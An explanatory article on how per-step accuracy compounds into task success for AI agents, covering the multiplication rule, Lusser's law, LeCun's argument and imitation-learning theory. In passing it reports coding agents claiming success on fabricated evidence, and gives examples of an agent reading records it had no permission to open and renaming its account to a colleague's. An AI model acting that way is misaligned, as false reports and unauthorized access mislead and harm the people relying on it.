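# How per-step accuracy translates into end-to-end task success in AI agents

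## Steps, tasks and what counts as success

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by choosing one action at a time, such as running a command, opening a web page or editing a file, and reading the result before it chooses the next. *Per-step accuracy*, or p, is the probability that a single step is right, given a stated history of earlier steps. *End-to-end success* is the probability that the agent achieves the goal of the whole task. A benchmark score for single decisions is not enough to predict end-to-end success. A long task has many steps that can go wrong, so an agent with a high p can still finish few tasks, but an agent that catches its own mistakes can finish most of them even with a middling p.

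### The agent loop

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the cycle inside Codex, the company's coding agent. The program sends the model text containing the user's request. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The program runs the call, appends the output to the text and queries the model again, repeating this until the model gives a final answer. The *harness* is the software around the model that builds its context, calls tools, tracks state and schedules checks. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) represent a run as an alternating sequence of states, actions and observations. The state covers both the agent and its environment, such as files, databases and accounts.

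Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, define a task as a desired end state together with a criterion that someone can check. Fixing a software bug is an ordinary example. Suppose an online shop's monthly sales report leaves out the last day of each month. A clean run might go like this:

1. Read the bug report.
2. Search the code for the function that builds the sales report.
3. Open the file.
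4. Write a short script that reproduces the missing day.
5. Run the script and see the bug.
6. Inspect the date comparison and settle on a cause.
7. Edit the comparison.
8. Run the script again.
9. Run the full test suite.
10. Submit the change.

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) divides real bug-fixing runs into diagnosis, reproduction of the problem, hypothesis and plan, implementation, and verification. These ten steps roughly follow that order. If verification fails, the agent repeats the sequence.

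### A step and its unit

A step is one decision or action that an observer can judge right or wrong, but researchers define its size differently. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, count one turn of the loop, with one piece of reasoning and one action, as a step. Majgaonkar and colleagues count the thought, the action and the result separately, which would turn the ten steps above into thirty. Ten of those would be results, which come from the environment and are not decisions. *AgentProg* (2025), a study of agents that operate smartphones, compares systems that query the model once, twice or three times in what each counts as one step. Larger units are also common. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, split the repair of a slow database query into four graded subtasks: find the root cause, write a fix that reduces the number of queries, keep the data intact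 and pass the tests.

The choice of unit changes p and the number of steps n together. Suppose the agent fixes 60% of bugs like the one in the sales report. If every step has to be right and errors are independent, end-to-end success equals p to the power n, and the same agent on the same task then has any of these accuracies:

| Unit of a step | n | p |
|---|---|---|
| Subtask | 4 | 88% |
| Turn of the loop | 10 | 95% |
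| Token (a word or word fragment that the model writes) | 3,000 | 99.98% |

These figures are equally correct, but each is meaningless without its unit. For example, a vendor reporting 95% accuracy per turn does not show that its agent is better than a rival's with 88% per subtask.

Measurements of real agents usually change the criterion for success along with the unit of work. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested an agent running on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, on five AI research tasks with three attempts at each. About 85% of the agent's tool calls ran without an error. It completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average, and it beat the strongest baseline method in one run out of 15. A tool call passed if it produced no error, even if it was the wrong command. A sub-task passed if it yielded a result that the grader could score, and a run passed only if it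 improved on published methods. Because the criteria differ, the three results can't be read as one accuracy decaying over longer stretches of work.

### What makes a step right

Many benchmarks compare each step with a recorded human demonstration. In *OmniGUI* (2026), another smartphone benchmark, the agent receives the correct history before every step and chooses the next action. An episode succeeds only if every action matches the demonstration, including the place tapped or the text typed. This scoring method takes few resources and is repeatable, but it marks good alternatives as wrong. *Act2Intention* (2026), which also scores steps by matching, gives the example of an agent that presses the phone's back button where the demonstration used the one inside the app. Alternatives are the norm in software, where Majgaonkar and colleagues found that only 21% to 34% of successful fixes,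 depending on the agent and the benchmark, changed all the functions that the reference fix changed.

A step can also be judged by its effect on the outcome. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restart an agent many times from the state just before a step and from the state just after it, and count how often it goes on to succeed. If 60% of the restarts before step 6 of the bug fix succeed, and 15% of those after it, then the diagnosis at step 6 lowered the chance of success by 45 percentage points. They applied this method to failed runs of a coding agent and asked four language models to mark the first mistake in each run. For 66% of the marks, the agent's chance of success did not fall at the marked step. No two models marked the same step in more than 21 of 57 runs, except for one closely related pair.

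That result is a reason for caution about any p based on a judge's reading of a transcript. The restart method also has limits, since it needed an average of 331 restarts per failed run and measures harm relative to one particular agent. Under this method, an obvious mistake counts as harmless if the agent reliably repairs it or was going to fail anyway.

The definition of p also specifies a history of earlier steps, usually one without mistakes. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) estimates p for the Towers of Hanoi puzzle from a random sample of steps, assuming that every earlier step was correct. Accuracy may be different after a mistake.

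### What makes a task finished

End-to-end success needs a criterion too. Anthropic, an AI company, separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. A flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Zhao and colleagues read 1,184 failed runs of coding agents and found that in 26% of them the agent had claimed success on fabricated evidence.

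Small differences in the success criterion can change the measured success rate. *MobileBench-OL* (2026) requires an agent both to meet the task's conditions and to declare the task complete, so an agent that does the task but keeps tapping until it reaches the step limit fails. Wang and colleagues distinguish task completion from *policy-compliant* completion, which also requires the agent to take only authorized actions and keep the required conditions intact. An agent that repairs the sales report but reads customer records it had no permission to open has completed the task, but not in a policy-compliant way. Using the stricter criterion can lower the end-to-end success rate but cannot raise it.

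### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering, the study of when one can justifiably trust a system, has separate words for three things that people usually call mistakes. The standard definitions come from a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so somebody has to decide where the chain of causes begins.

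In the bug-fixing run, the fault might be that the agent misreads a line of output at step 5. The resulting errors are the false information in its context and, two steps later, a wrong line in the file. A failure occurs if the agent submits the change and the last day of the month is still missing.

Many errors never cause a failure. Avižienis and colleagues note that redundancy may stop an error, the system may never need the part of the state that is wrong, or something may overwrite it. When the script at step 8 shows the day still missing and the agent replaces its edit, the error disappears and the user never learns of it. Their scheme repeats at every level, since a component's failure is a fault in the system that contains it. A bad patch is a failure of the agent and a fault in the shop's software. Likewise, a wrong step is a failure of the model but only a fault in the run, which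 may still succeed, so p alone does not determine end-to-end success.

Agent researchers, including Zhao and colleagues, tend to use "error" to mean a wrong step, and the per-step error rate (one minus p) uses the word in the same sense. An agent is in a *contaminated state* when it has made an error and not yet undone it, but can still succeed at the task.

### Fatal and recoverable errors

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) lists deleting a record, submitting a form, sending a message and committing a payment as actions an agent may be unable to reverse. A wrong edit to a file under version control, by contrast, can be undone with one command.

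An error can be fatal to the task even when the action is reversible. Zhao and colleagues describe an agent that had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without any message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built the whole site in the wrong folder, and the first system error appeared at step 23. Moving the files would have been easy, but Zhao and colleagues consider the run lost from step 6, after which the agent never revisited its assumption. They call such errors "empirically unrecoverable", meaning that they saw no recovery but do not claim that none was possible. Shen and colleagues define a measurable *point of no return* as the step from which the agent's chance of success stays below 15%, with a stated statistical confidence. This point depends on the agent and how many steps it has left, as well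 as on the damage done.

Successful runs often include errors that the agent recovers from. Zhao and colleagues also examined 610 successful runs by seven models from 2025. In 71% of them, the agent had recovered from at least one error, and the other 29% showed no observable mistake. It is less certain how far this applies to other work, because the runs took place in sandboxed command-line environments, where an agent can usually try again with little harm. An agent that makes payments has less room to recover from a mistake.

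### Required and realized steps

Recovering from errors adds steps to a run. Chen and colleagues treat the *horizon* of a task, the number of decisions or actions needed to complete it, as a property of the task, not of the system attempting it. Wang and colleagues distinguish this required horizon from the realized one, the number a run actually takes, and note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty.

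Suppose the agent in the sales-report example settles on a wrong cause at step 6, makes a wrong edit at step 7, sees the script fail at step 8, and then repeats all three steps correctly. The run takes thirteen steps instead of the required ten, and eleven of the thirteen (85%) are right. If every run went this way, the agent would finish every task. But raising 0.85 to the power 10 predicts a success rate of about 20%, and using all thirteen steps lowers the prediction to about 12%. The second prediction is worse because the formula counts the three repeated steps as three more chances to fail.

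Failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones. Majgaonkar and colleagues found them 12.6% to 82.5% longer, depending on the agent and the benchmark. *AgentProg* reports that its agent averaged 129.6 steps over all attempts and 37.7 over successful ones. Part of this gap comes from trial and error in the failed attempts and part from short tasks being easier, so the length of a run is weak evidence for either cause. Step limits can also make a slow recovery count as a failure. *MobileBench-OL*, for example, stops an agent at three times the number of steps that a person would ideally need.

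Some steps also matter more than others. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague where some code was. It changed the name on its own account to the colleague's, sent the question to somebody else, and then waited for 81 turns. Of the 98 actions in the run, only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent, so an average over all 98 would mostly reflect the waiting.

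### One question in three fields

Reliability engineers study how the reliability of a machine depends on the reliability of its parts. In agent evaluation, the parts are steps and the whole is a task. Engineers define reliability as the chance that a system keeps doing its job for a given time under given conditions, and Khanal and colleagues apply this definition to agents, replacing time with task length. Researchers on brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into choices such as letters on a screen, have a similar problem. A user who picks the right letter nine times in ten still has to spell a whole sentence, and every correction requires more selections that can also go wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests current models on elementary single-turn skills because a basic error can cause a longer task that depends on those skills to fail.

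Researchers in all three fields therefore ask what besides p is needed to predict end-to-end success. The number of required steps matters, but even for a two-step task, p and the number of steps don't determine the success rate. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose two steps both depend on the toss of one fair coin. Each step is right half the time, so multiplying the two accuracies predicts a 25% success rate. But the agent finishes half its tasks if both steps are right on heads, and none if one step needs heads and the other needs tails.

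## The multiplication rule and its assumptions

If a task requires all n steps to be right, and each step is right with probability p no matter how the other steps turned out, then the probability of end-to-end success is pⁿ. This is the *multiplication rule*. Out of 1,000 runs, about 1,000 × p get through the first step, 1,000 × p² through the first two, and 1,000 × pⁿ through all of them.

The multiplication rule does not require full independence. The chance that all n steps are right is always a product of conditional accuracies: the first step's accuracy, times the second's after a right first step, times the third's after two right steps, and so on. In the coin-toss example, the second step's accuracy after a right first step is 1 if both steps need the same side and 0 if they need opposite sides, so the products give the correct success rates, 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 0 = 0. Liu, Wang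 and colleagues (2026) use the same reasoning in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* to prove a guarantee for models that solve a problem in stages. If the chance of getting the next stage right is at least q after every correct history, the chance of getting all N stages right is at least q to the power N, even if the stages depend on one another.

The meaning of pⁿ therefore depends on what p measures. If p is the accuracy of a step when all earlier steps were correct, and is the same at every step, then pⁿ is exactly the probability of a run without mistakes. If p is an average over all the steps in a set of recorded runs, including those after a mistake, then raising it to the power n is justified only when errors are independent.

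### Lusser's law

Engineers encountered the rule in the German missile programme of the Second World War. *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994) reports that the first ten V-1 flying bombs all failed, either exploding on the launch pad or coming down in the English Channel, although the builders had taken care to use high-quality parts. Robert Lusser then derived the rule that when components are *in series*, meaning they must all work for the system to work, the system's reliability is the product of the components' reliabilities. A missile with 100 critical parts, each 99% reliable, would work 37% of the time.

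Accounts of Lusser's role differ. Høyland and Rausand describe him as a mathematician brought in as a consultant, but EBSCO's *German V-1 and V-2 Weapons Are Deployed* names him as the designer of the V-1's airframe. Rausand and Haugen, in *History of Risk Assessment*, credit the formula jointly to Lusser and another mathematician, Eric Pieruschka. In the mid-1950s Lusser ran the reliability section at Redstone Arsenal, the American missile centre in Alabama. The rule still carries his name, as in The American Spectator's *Lusser's Law*.

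American manufacturers first responded to unreliable systems by buying better materials and designing better parts. Høyland and Rausand say this helped, though the manufacturers probably did little systematic analysis of the problem. Raising an agent's per-step accuracy, p, is the same remedy. The analogy is limited because an agent can go back and redo a step, whereas a part that breaks in flight stays broken.

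### Accuracy and task length

Under the multiplication rule, small differences in p become very large differences in end-to-end success:

| p | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 0.003% | effectively 0 |
| 0.99 | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

In the three cells between 34% and 37%, the agent makes an average of one mistake per run (n(1 − p) = 1). When p is close to 1, pⁿ is approximately exp(−n(1 − p)), so the success rate depends almost entirely on the expected number of mistakes. About 37% of runs succeed when that number is one, about 14% when it is two, and fewer than 1% when it is five.

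Solving the rule for n gives the number of steps that an agent can complete with success rate s:

n = ln s / ln p

The 50% length is 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 steps at p = 0.999. When p is close to 1, ln p is close to −(1 − p), so the 50% length is roughly 0.69/(1 − p), and halving the error rate doubles that length. Tasks must be much shorter if the required success rate is higher. An agent with p = 0.99 can complete only 10 steps with 90% success, and a single step with 99% success.

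Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive this formula by assuming that accuracy is constant and independent across steps and that the model never corrects itself. They use it to argue that benchmarks made of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. Suppose the task length that a model completes half the time starts at one step and doubles every year. The required per-step accuracy rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and 99%. The yearly gain shrinks from 21 percentage points to one, so someone who looked only at single-step scores would conclude that progress had nearly stopped, even though the task length grew from 1 step to 64.

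I would not call these gains "small" without a qualification, though.

Raising per-step accuracy from 98% to 99% means eliminating half of the remaining errors, and the formula doesn't measure how hard that is. Accuracies this close to 1 are also difficult to measure. If an evaluator samples 1,000 steps and finds 10 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the 50% length could be anywhere from 38 to 144 steps. Sinha and colleagues also do not believe that real accuracy is constant, since it fell during the runs in their experiments.

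### LeCun's argument against autoregressive models

The computer scientist Yann LeCun used the same formula to argue that today's language models are a dead end. These models are *autoregressive*: they write one token at a time, choosing each based on the tokens before it. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) pictured all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. If each token has a probability e of leaving the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. LeCun concluded that such models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the probability of success would halve about every 70 tokens at an error rate of 1%, and every 700 tokens, roughly a page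 of English, at 0.1%. Brown University (2026) reported in April that LeCun still saw the approach as essentially a dead end.

The argument assumes that errors are independent, that the error rate is constant, that the model cannot correct an error, and that only a narrow set of continuations is correct.

LeCun concedes that independence is "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that errors cluster, because after one consequential mistake the model generates tokens consistent with it. Clustering leaves more answers free of errors. Suppose 100 answers of 100 tokens each contain 100 wrong tokens in total. If the errors fall at random, about 37 answers have none, but if they come in bunches of ten, about 90 have none. The objection applies to estimates that take e from an average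 error rate. It applies less to LeCun's argument, because he defines e as the chance of leaving the tree of correct answers. If that chance is constant for an answer that is correct so far, multiplying the conditional probabilities gives (1 − e)ⁿ, no matter how errors cluster after the first one.

The constant rate is a weaker point. Arbuzov and colleagues divide tokens into k *key tokens*, such as factual claims and logical operators, and a remainder that grammar and context largely determine. The probability of a correct text is then

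(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non the much lower rate on the others. They cite a measurement in which about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended on distant context. How well a model predicted those tokens correlated strongly with its performance on other tasks, while its predictions of the remaining 91% had almost no correlation with it.

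Concentrating the errors in a few key tokens does not by itself raise the success rate. In a text of 1,000 tokens with one expected error, 90 key tokens might carry all the risk. Each would have an error rate of 1.1%, and the success rate would still be 37%. The success rate for longer texts depends on how the number of key tokens, k, grows with text length, n. If the text becomes four times as long and k also quadruples, success falls to 1.8%. If k grows with the square root of n, success falls to 13%, and if k stays at 90, it remains at 37%. Arbuzov and colleagues favour slow growth, reasoning that even a book-length argument involves a limited number of critical decisions. But if key tokens remain 9% of the text, k grows in proportion to n and success still decays exponentially. Arbuzov and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark,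 so their paper shows how LeCun's conclusion could be false but not that it is.

The premise that models cannot correct errors has drawn the bluntest replies. In the comments on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the writer Gwern pointed out that a model reasoning in writing can give a wrong estimate and then revise it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. A defender of LeCun answered that the human writing used to train models contains few examples of recovery from the kinds of mistakes models make. In the defender's example, a model that wrongly writes in a chess commentary that a queen has been captured continues as if it had been, since chess books don't contain that sort of error. The defender expected models to keep producing correct grammar indefinitely, because the internet is full of small slips followed by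 correct text, but expected scientific papers to be much harder, because scientists do most of their thinking out of public view. The defender also found it discouraging that halving the error rate "merely doubles" the coherent length, a doubling that Sinha and colleagues count as good news.

This exchange turns the premise into a question about training data, and the essay quotes a remark that the problem does not come from "the autoregressive part". An agent's environment can also expose its mistakes. In Miranda's example, a proof checker rejects an invalid step, and the system can then back up and try again. Miranda proposes comparing LeCun's formula with a model that includes a chance of recovery at every step. If the recovery model fits the data better, LeCun's argument is still valid algebra but false "as a model of the system we actually run".

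The set of correct answers may not be narrow. Another commenter on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* noted that an output can take many paths and still be acceptable, just as most successful bug fixes differ from the reference fix. The width of the set depends on its definition. If the smaller tree contains every text that can still end in a right answer, a text with a false sentence stays inside the tree as long as the model could still correct it. No departure from the tree is then reversible, so the third premise is true by definition, but e is no longer the rate of visible mistakes and could be far smaller than that rate.

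LeCun's conclusion therefore requires the chance of an irreversible error to stay above some fixed positive level at every token, however long the text. Writing one token at a time does not guarantee this. Even where the condition holds, its practical importance depends on the error rate e. At one irreversible error per million tokens, the chance of having made no such error would fall to 50% only after about 693,000 tokens.

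### Bounds without independence

The average accuracy of each step is alone enough to put limits on the success rate. Suppose each of n steps is wrong in a fraction e of all runs. The share of runs with at least one wrong step can range from e, if all the errors fall in the same runs, to ne, if no run contains more than one error. The probability that all n steps are right therefore lies between 1 − ne (or zero, if that is negative) and 1 − e.

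The two coin-toss agents are at opposite ends of their range of possible task success rates, 0 to 0.5. For n = 50 steps and a per-step error rate of e = 0.01, the range is 0.50 to 0.99, and independence gives 0.605. At the same error rate, the lower limit reaches zero at 100 steps, so for long tasks the average accuracy alone rules out almost no success rates.

For a given per-step accuracy, where the success rate falls within the range depends on whether errors cluster in the same runs or spread across different ones. A misread instruction can cause errors at many steps of one run, which leaves more of the other runs free of errors and puts success above pⁿ. An agent that checks everything twice after its first mistake would spread its errors over more runs, which would put success below pⁿ.

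The lower limit is more useful to a designer who needs high reliability. An error rate of at most 0.005% per step is enough for 95% success over 1,000 steps, however the errors depend on one another. If the errors were independent, the rate could be only slightly higher, at 0.0051%.

### The HORIZON benchmark

Testing the rule requires tasks that differ in length and little else. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built such tasks for a benchmark called HORIZON. They defined a task's length as the fewest actions an ideal agent would need, which is eight for finding and buying headphones under $200. They lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps, such as permission checks, or by joining several tasks into one. They then tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, two models from 2025, on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and a pair of simulated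 robot arms.

The overall pattern they describe does not fit a constant p. Success held fairly steady or declined gradually over the first extensions and then dropped sharply, except in the robot tasks, which became much harder straight away. Under the multiplication rule, every added step removes the same fraction of the remaining successes, so the curve is steepest at the beginning and then flattens. A plateau followed by a drop suggests that the error rate rises with task length.

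Two features of the design weaken this evidence. The curves plot success against the number of extensions, and one extension can add one step or several, so the curves might have a different shape if plotted against the number of steps. Wang, Bai and colleagues also chose web and operating-system tasks that GPT-5-mini had completed with 100% success in a baseline run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, which would exaggerate the first decline.

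For the robot arms they give exact success rates at four lengths, which makes a direct check possible. The table compares these with a curve that loses a constant fraction at each extension, fitted to the first and last values:

| | Shortest | Second | Third | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 variants, observed | 92.6% | 40.7% | 25.9% | 7.4% |
| Constant factor of 0.43 | 92.6% | 39.9% | 17.2% | 7.4% |
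| Claude 4, observed | 96.3% | 25.9% | 11.1% | 3.7% |
| Constant factor of 0.34 | 96.3% | 32.5% | 11.0% | 3.7% |

The intermediate values agree to within about one standard deviation, so the shape is compatible with the rule. This is weak support, because the percentages seem to come from only nine tasks, each run three times.

Success appears to have fallen faster with task length than the multiplication rule predicts. If tasks of the second length combine two of the shortest tasks, the rule predicts success rates of 86% and 93%, about two to four times what the models achieved. Recovery can't explain the gap, since it would raise success, and in this test the model had to write its whole plan before the simulator carried it out. A more likely explanation is that the subtasks interfere with each other. In one failed plan, the arm moves to a second cube while still gripping the first. Each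 pick-up might have worked alone, but a step's accuracy on its own poorly predicted its accuracy after another step.

### The rule as a null model

According to Chen and colleagues, it is an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks. The multiplication rule is a good *null model* rather than such a theory. It predicts what would happen if accuracy were constant and no error were ever repaired. An evaluator can measure p on a sample of steps with correct histories, count the required steps, n, and compare pⁿ with the observed success rate.

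For the agent that repairs the sales report, with p = 0.95 and ten steps, the predicted success rate is 60%. If it finishes 80% of such tasks, some of its mistakes must be harmless or repaired. Clustered errors cannot explain the difference, because p is already the accuracy of a step when all earlier steps were correct. If it finishes 35%, its accuracy probably falls as runs get longer, its steps interfere with each other, or the sample left out the hard steps. A result of 60% would not confirm the assumptions, since repairs and declining accuracy can cancel out.

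The rule also helps developers decide where to spend effort. An agent that cannot repair its errors needs 99.99% accuracy per step to finish 90% of 1,000-step tasks. A developer whose agent is at 99% would have to eliminate about 99 of every 100 errors to get there, and may do better by shortening the task or giving the agent a way to undo its mistakes.

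## Accuracy after a correct history and after the agent's own errors

An evaluator who measures per-step accuracy only on steps with a correct history never sees the agent continue from its own mistakes, as it has to in a real run. If the agent repairing the sales report settles on a wrong cause at step 6, its context at step 7 contains that false belief, and by step 8 the file also contains a wrong edit.

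Let p₀ be the probability that an agent gets a step right when it has made no errors so far, and p₁ the probability when it has made at least one. A benchmark that supplies the correct history before every step, as *OmniGUI* does, measures only p₀.

### A small example

Suppose p₀ is 0.99 and p₁ is 0.90, and the agent never gets back to a clean state after its first error. The expected number of errors in n steps is then

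n(1 − p₁) − (p₀ − p₁)(1 − p₀ⁿ)/(1 − p₀)

| Steps | Errors if accuracy stays at 0.99 | Errors if it falls to 0.90 after the first error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 91 |

Over short runs, the extra errors grow with the square of the length, so going from 10 to 20 steps raises them from 0.04 to 0.16. Once nearly every run contains an error, they grow linearly, by one error for every ten steps.

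The chance of a flawless 100-step run is 36.6% in both columns, because p₁ applies only after an error. The fall in accuracy therefore matters only for tasks that can survive an error. In those tasks, the agent has to repair each further error, and any of them may be irreversible.

The fall in accuracy after an error also distorts averages. In the last column, 4.3 of every 100 steps are wrong, so recorded 100-step runs would show an average accuracy of 95.7%. Raising 95.7% to the 100th power predicts that 1.2% of runs will be flawless, about one-thirtieth of the correct share.

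### The quadratic bound

Researchers in imitation learning, which trains a program called a *policy* to copy an expert's choices, studied this problem before language-model agents existed. In the simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, the policy learns from recorded expert runs to predict what the expert did in each state, so all its training examples come from states the expert reached.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that when a policy is trained to imitate an expert, its loss beyond the expert's can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose the policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction e of the states the expert visits, and the loss at each step is between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the policy's total loss can exceed the expert's by up to T²e.

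The bound comes from comparing the policy with a deterministic expert that starts in the same state and faces the same random outcomes. The two stay in the same states as long as they choose the same actions. The chance that they disagree at least once in T steps is at most Te, the sum of the per-step disagreement rates. After the first disagreement, the policy may be in a state that no demonstration covered. The worst case is then a cost of 1 at every remaining step, or at most T in total, so the extra cost is at most Te times T, or T²e. With e = 0.001 and T = 100, this limit is 10. If each disagreement added one unit of cost and had no further consequences, the extra cost would be 0.1.

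Some problems do behave this badly. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. Given the correct previous item, it errs at rate e. Running on its own output, it makes an expected

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)^(T+1))/(4e) + 1/2

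mistakes. At e = 0.01 and T = 100 that is about 29 mistakes instead of one. The formula fits a program that tracks whether a switch is on or off: once it has the state wrong, every answer is wrong until a second slip happens to reverse the first.

The bound is only an upper limit, though, and often a very high one. For the agent in the small example, it is 100 errors in 100 steps, which is the most any agent could make, while the expected number is 4.3.

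### Training on the learner's own states

If the trouble is that the policy has never seen the states its mistakes lead to, an obvious remedy is to show it those states. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), does so in rounds:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy do the task, and ask the expert what it would have done in each state the policy reached.
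3. Add these answers to the data and train a new policy on everything collected so far.
4. Repeat, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

Their guarantee replaces T²e with uTe, where e is the policy's error rate on the states it reaches itself, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the policy controls the first t steps and the expert controls the rest, giving the policy one more step changes the total cost only if the policy disagrees with the expert at that step, and then adds at most u. Disagreements occur at rate e, so over T steps the extra cost is at most uTe. With e = 0.001, T = 100 and u = 2, that is 0.2.

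The improvement depends on u being small, meaning an expert could recover quickly. u might be one or two steps after a wrong edit under version control, but it could be as large as T after an irreversible payment, which would make the bound quadratic again. DAgger also needs an expert who can label any state the policy reaches, and a training method whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Even then, some policy has to achieve a low error rate on all the collected states, which the theorem does not guarantee. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) stresses these assumptions and describes a variant, ThriftyDAgger, that reduces the expert's work by asking for help only in states that look unfamiliar or risky.

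### What later theory revised

For more than a decade, researchers commonly read the quadratic bound as showing that copying recorded runs is inherently worse than learning with a live expert. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that this is not so in general. They analysed cloning with the *logarithmic loss*, which penalizes a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability and is also the standard loss for training language models. If the expert is deterministic and the learner can represent the expert's policy, then with probability 1 − δ the policy falls short of the expert by at most

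8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/N

where N is the number of demonstrations, R the range of the total reward for a run, and |Π| the number of candidate policies.

The length T does not appear in the bound. If the reward is 1 for a finished task, the bound is the same for long and short tasks, provided the learner uses the same parameters at every step, so that |Π| doesn't grow with T. If every step carries its own reward, R equals T and the bound grows linearly with T. The older argument bounds the chance of ever leaving the expert's path by adding up T separate error rates, whereas training with the logarithmic loss fits the probability of whole runs, which bounds that chance directly. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, even access to a live expert cannot improve on linear growth. When they trained policies for a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall relative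 to the expert did not increase with length.

Their conditions are demanding, and later papers examine what happens without them. A small model trained to copy a large one, the expert, often cannot represent the expert's behaviour. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, proved that errors then amplify again. With any training objective that sums a per-token loss, the trained model can be worse than the best model in its class by a factor proportional to sequence length. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, report that querying the expert during the learner's own runs can ease this problem, because the learner then needs to represent only how good each action is, which can be much simpler than the expert's full behaviour.

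Noise in the demonstrations is at least as serious. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an expert whose actions are sometimes replaced by random ones. The number of demonstrations a learner needs to match the clean expert from recordings alone grows exponentially with T. If 5% of actions are noise, only about one in 169 recordings of 100 steps is noise-free. If the learner can query the same noisy expert in the states it reaches itself, the requirement grows only polynomially.

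Human text is noisy, and no model perfectly represents the people who wrote it, so the revised theory doesn't rule out compounding errors in language models. It does support the defender of LeCun who blamed the lack of recovery examples in the training data, because those examples are what the live expert provides. But none of these theorems gives the value of p₁ for an actual model.

### The self-conditioning experiments

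Sinha and colleagues measured how a model's accuracy depends on errors in its history. They chose a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge, to isolate mistakes of execution. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. An answer counts as right if the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. One mistake therefore doesn't make every later answer wrong, as it would in the switch example.

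They first tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, two open-weight families from 2025, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, so its accuracy per turn after a correct history must have averaged below 95.5%. The models could look up numbers or add them almost perfectly when asked to do only one, so the difficulty lay in combining the two while keeping track of the total.

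This early decline shows that p₀ itself falls during a run. The models' own errors cannot have caused it, because a run that is still flawless contains none.

To test the effect of errors separately, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen fraction of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The histories had the same number of turns and differed only in correctness. After a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than on the first turn, which is an effect of context length. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call *self-conditioning*.

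Larger models were more accurate at turn 100 after a correct history, and models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect. But even these very large models became less accurate as more errors were injected into the history. A benchmark that supplies a correct history would therefore not reveal this weakness.

Sinha and colleagues suspect that self-conditioning comes from how models learn. A model trained to continue text plausibly is more likely to produce another wrong sum after a page of wrong sums, just as it picks up a pattern from correct examples in a prompt.

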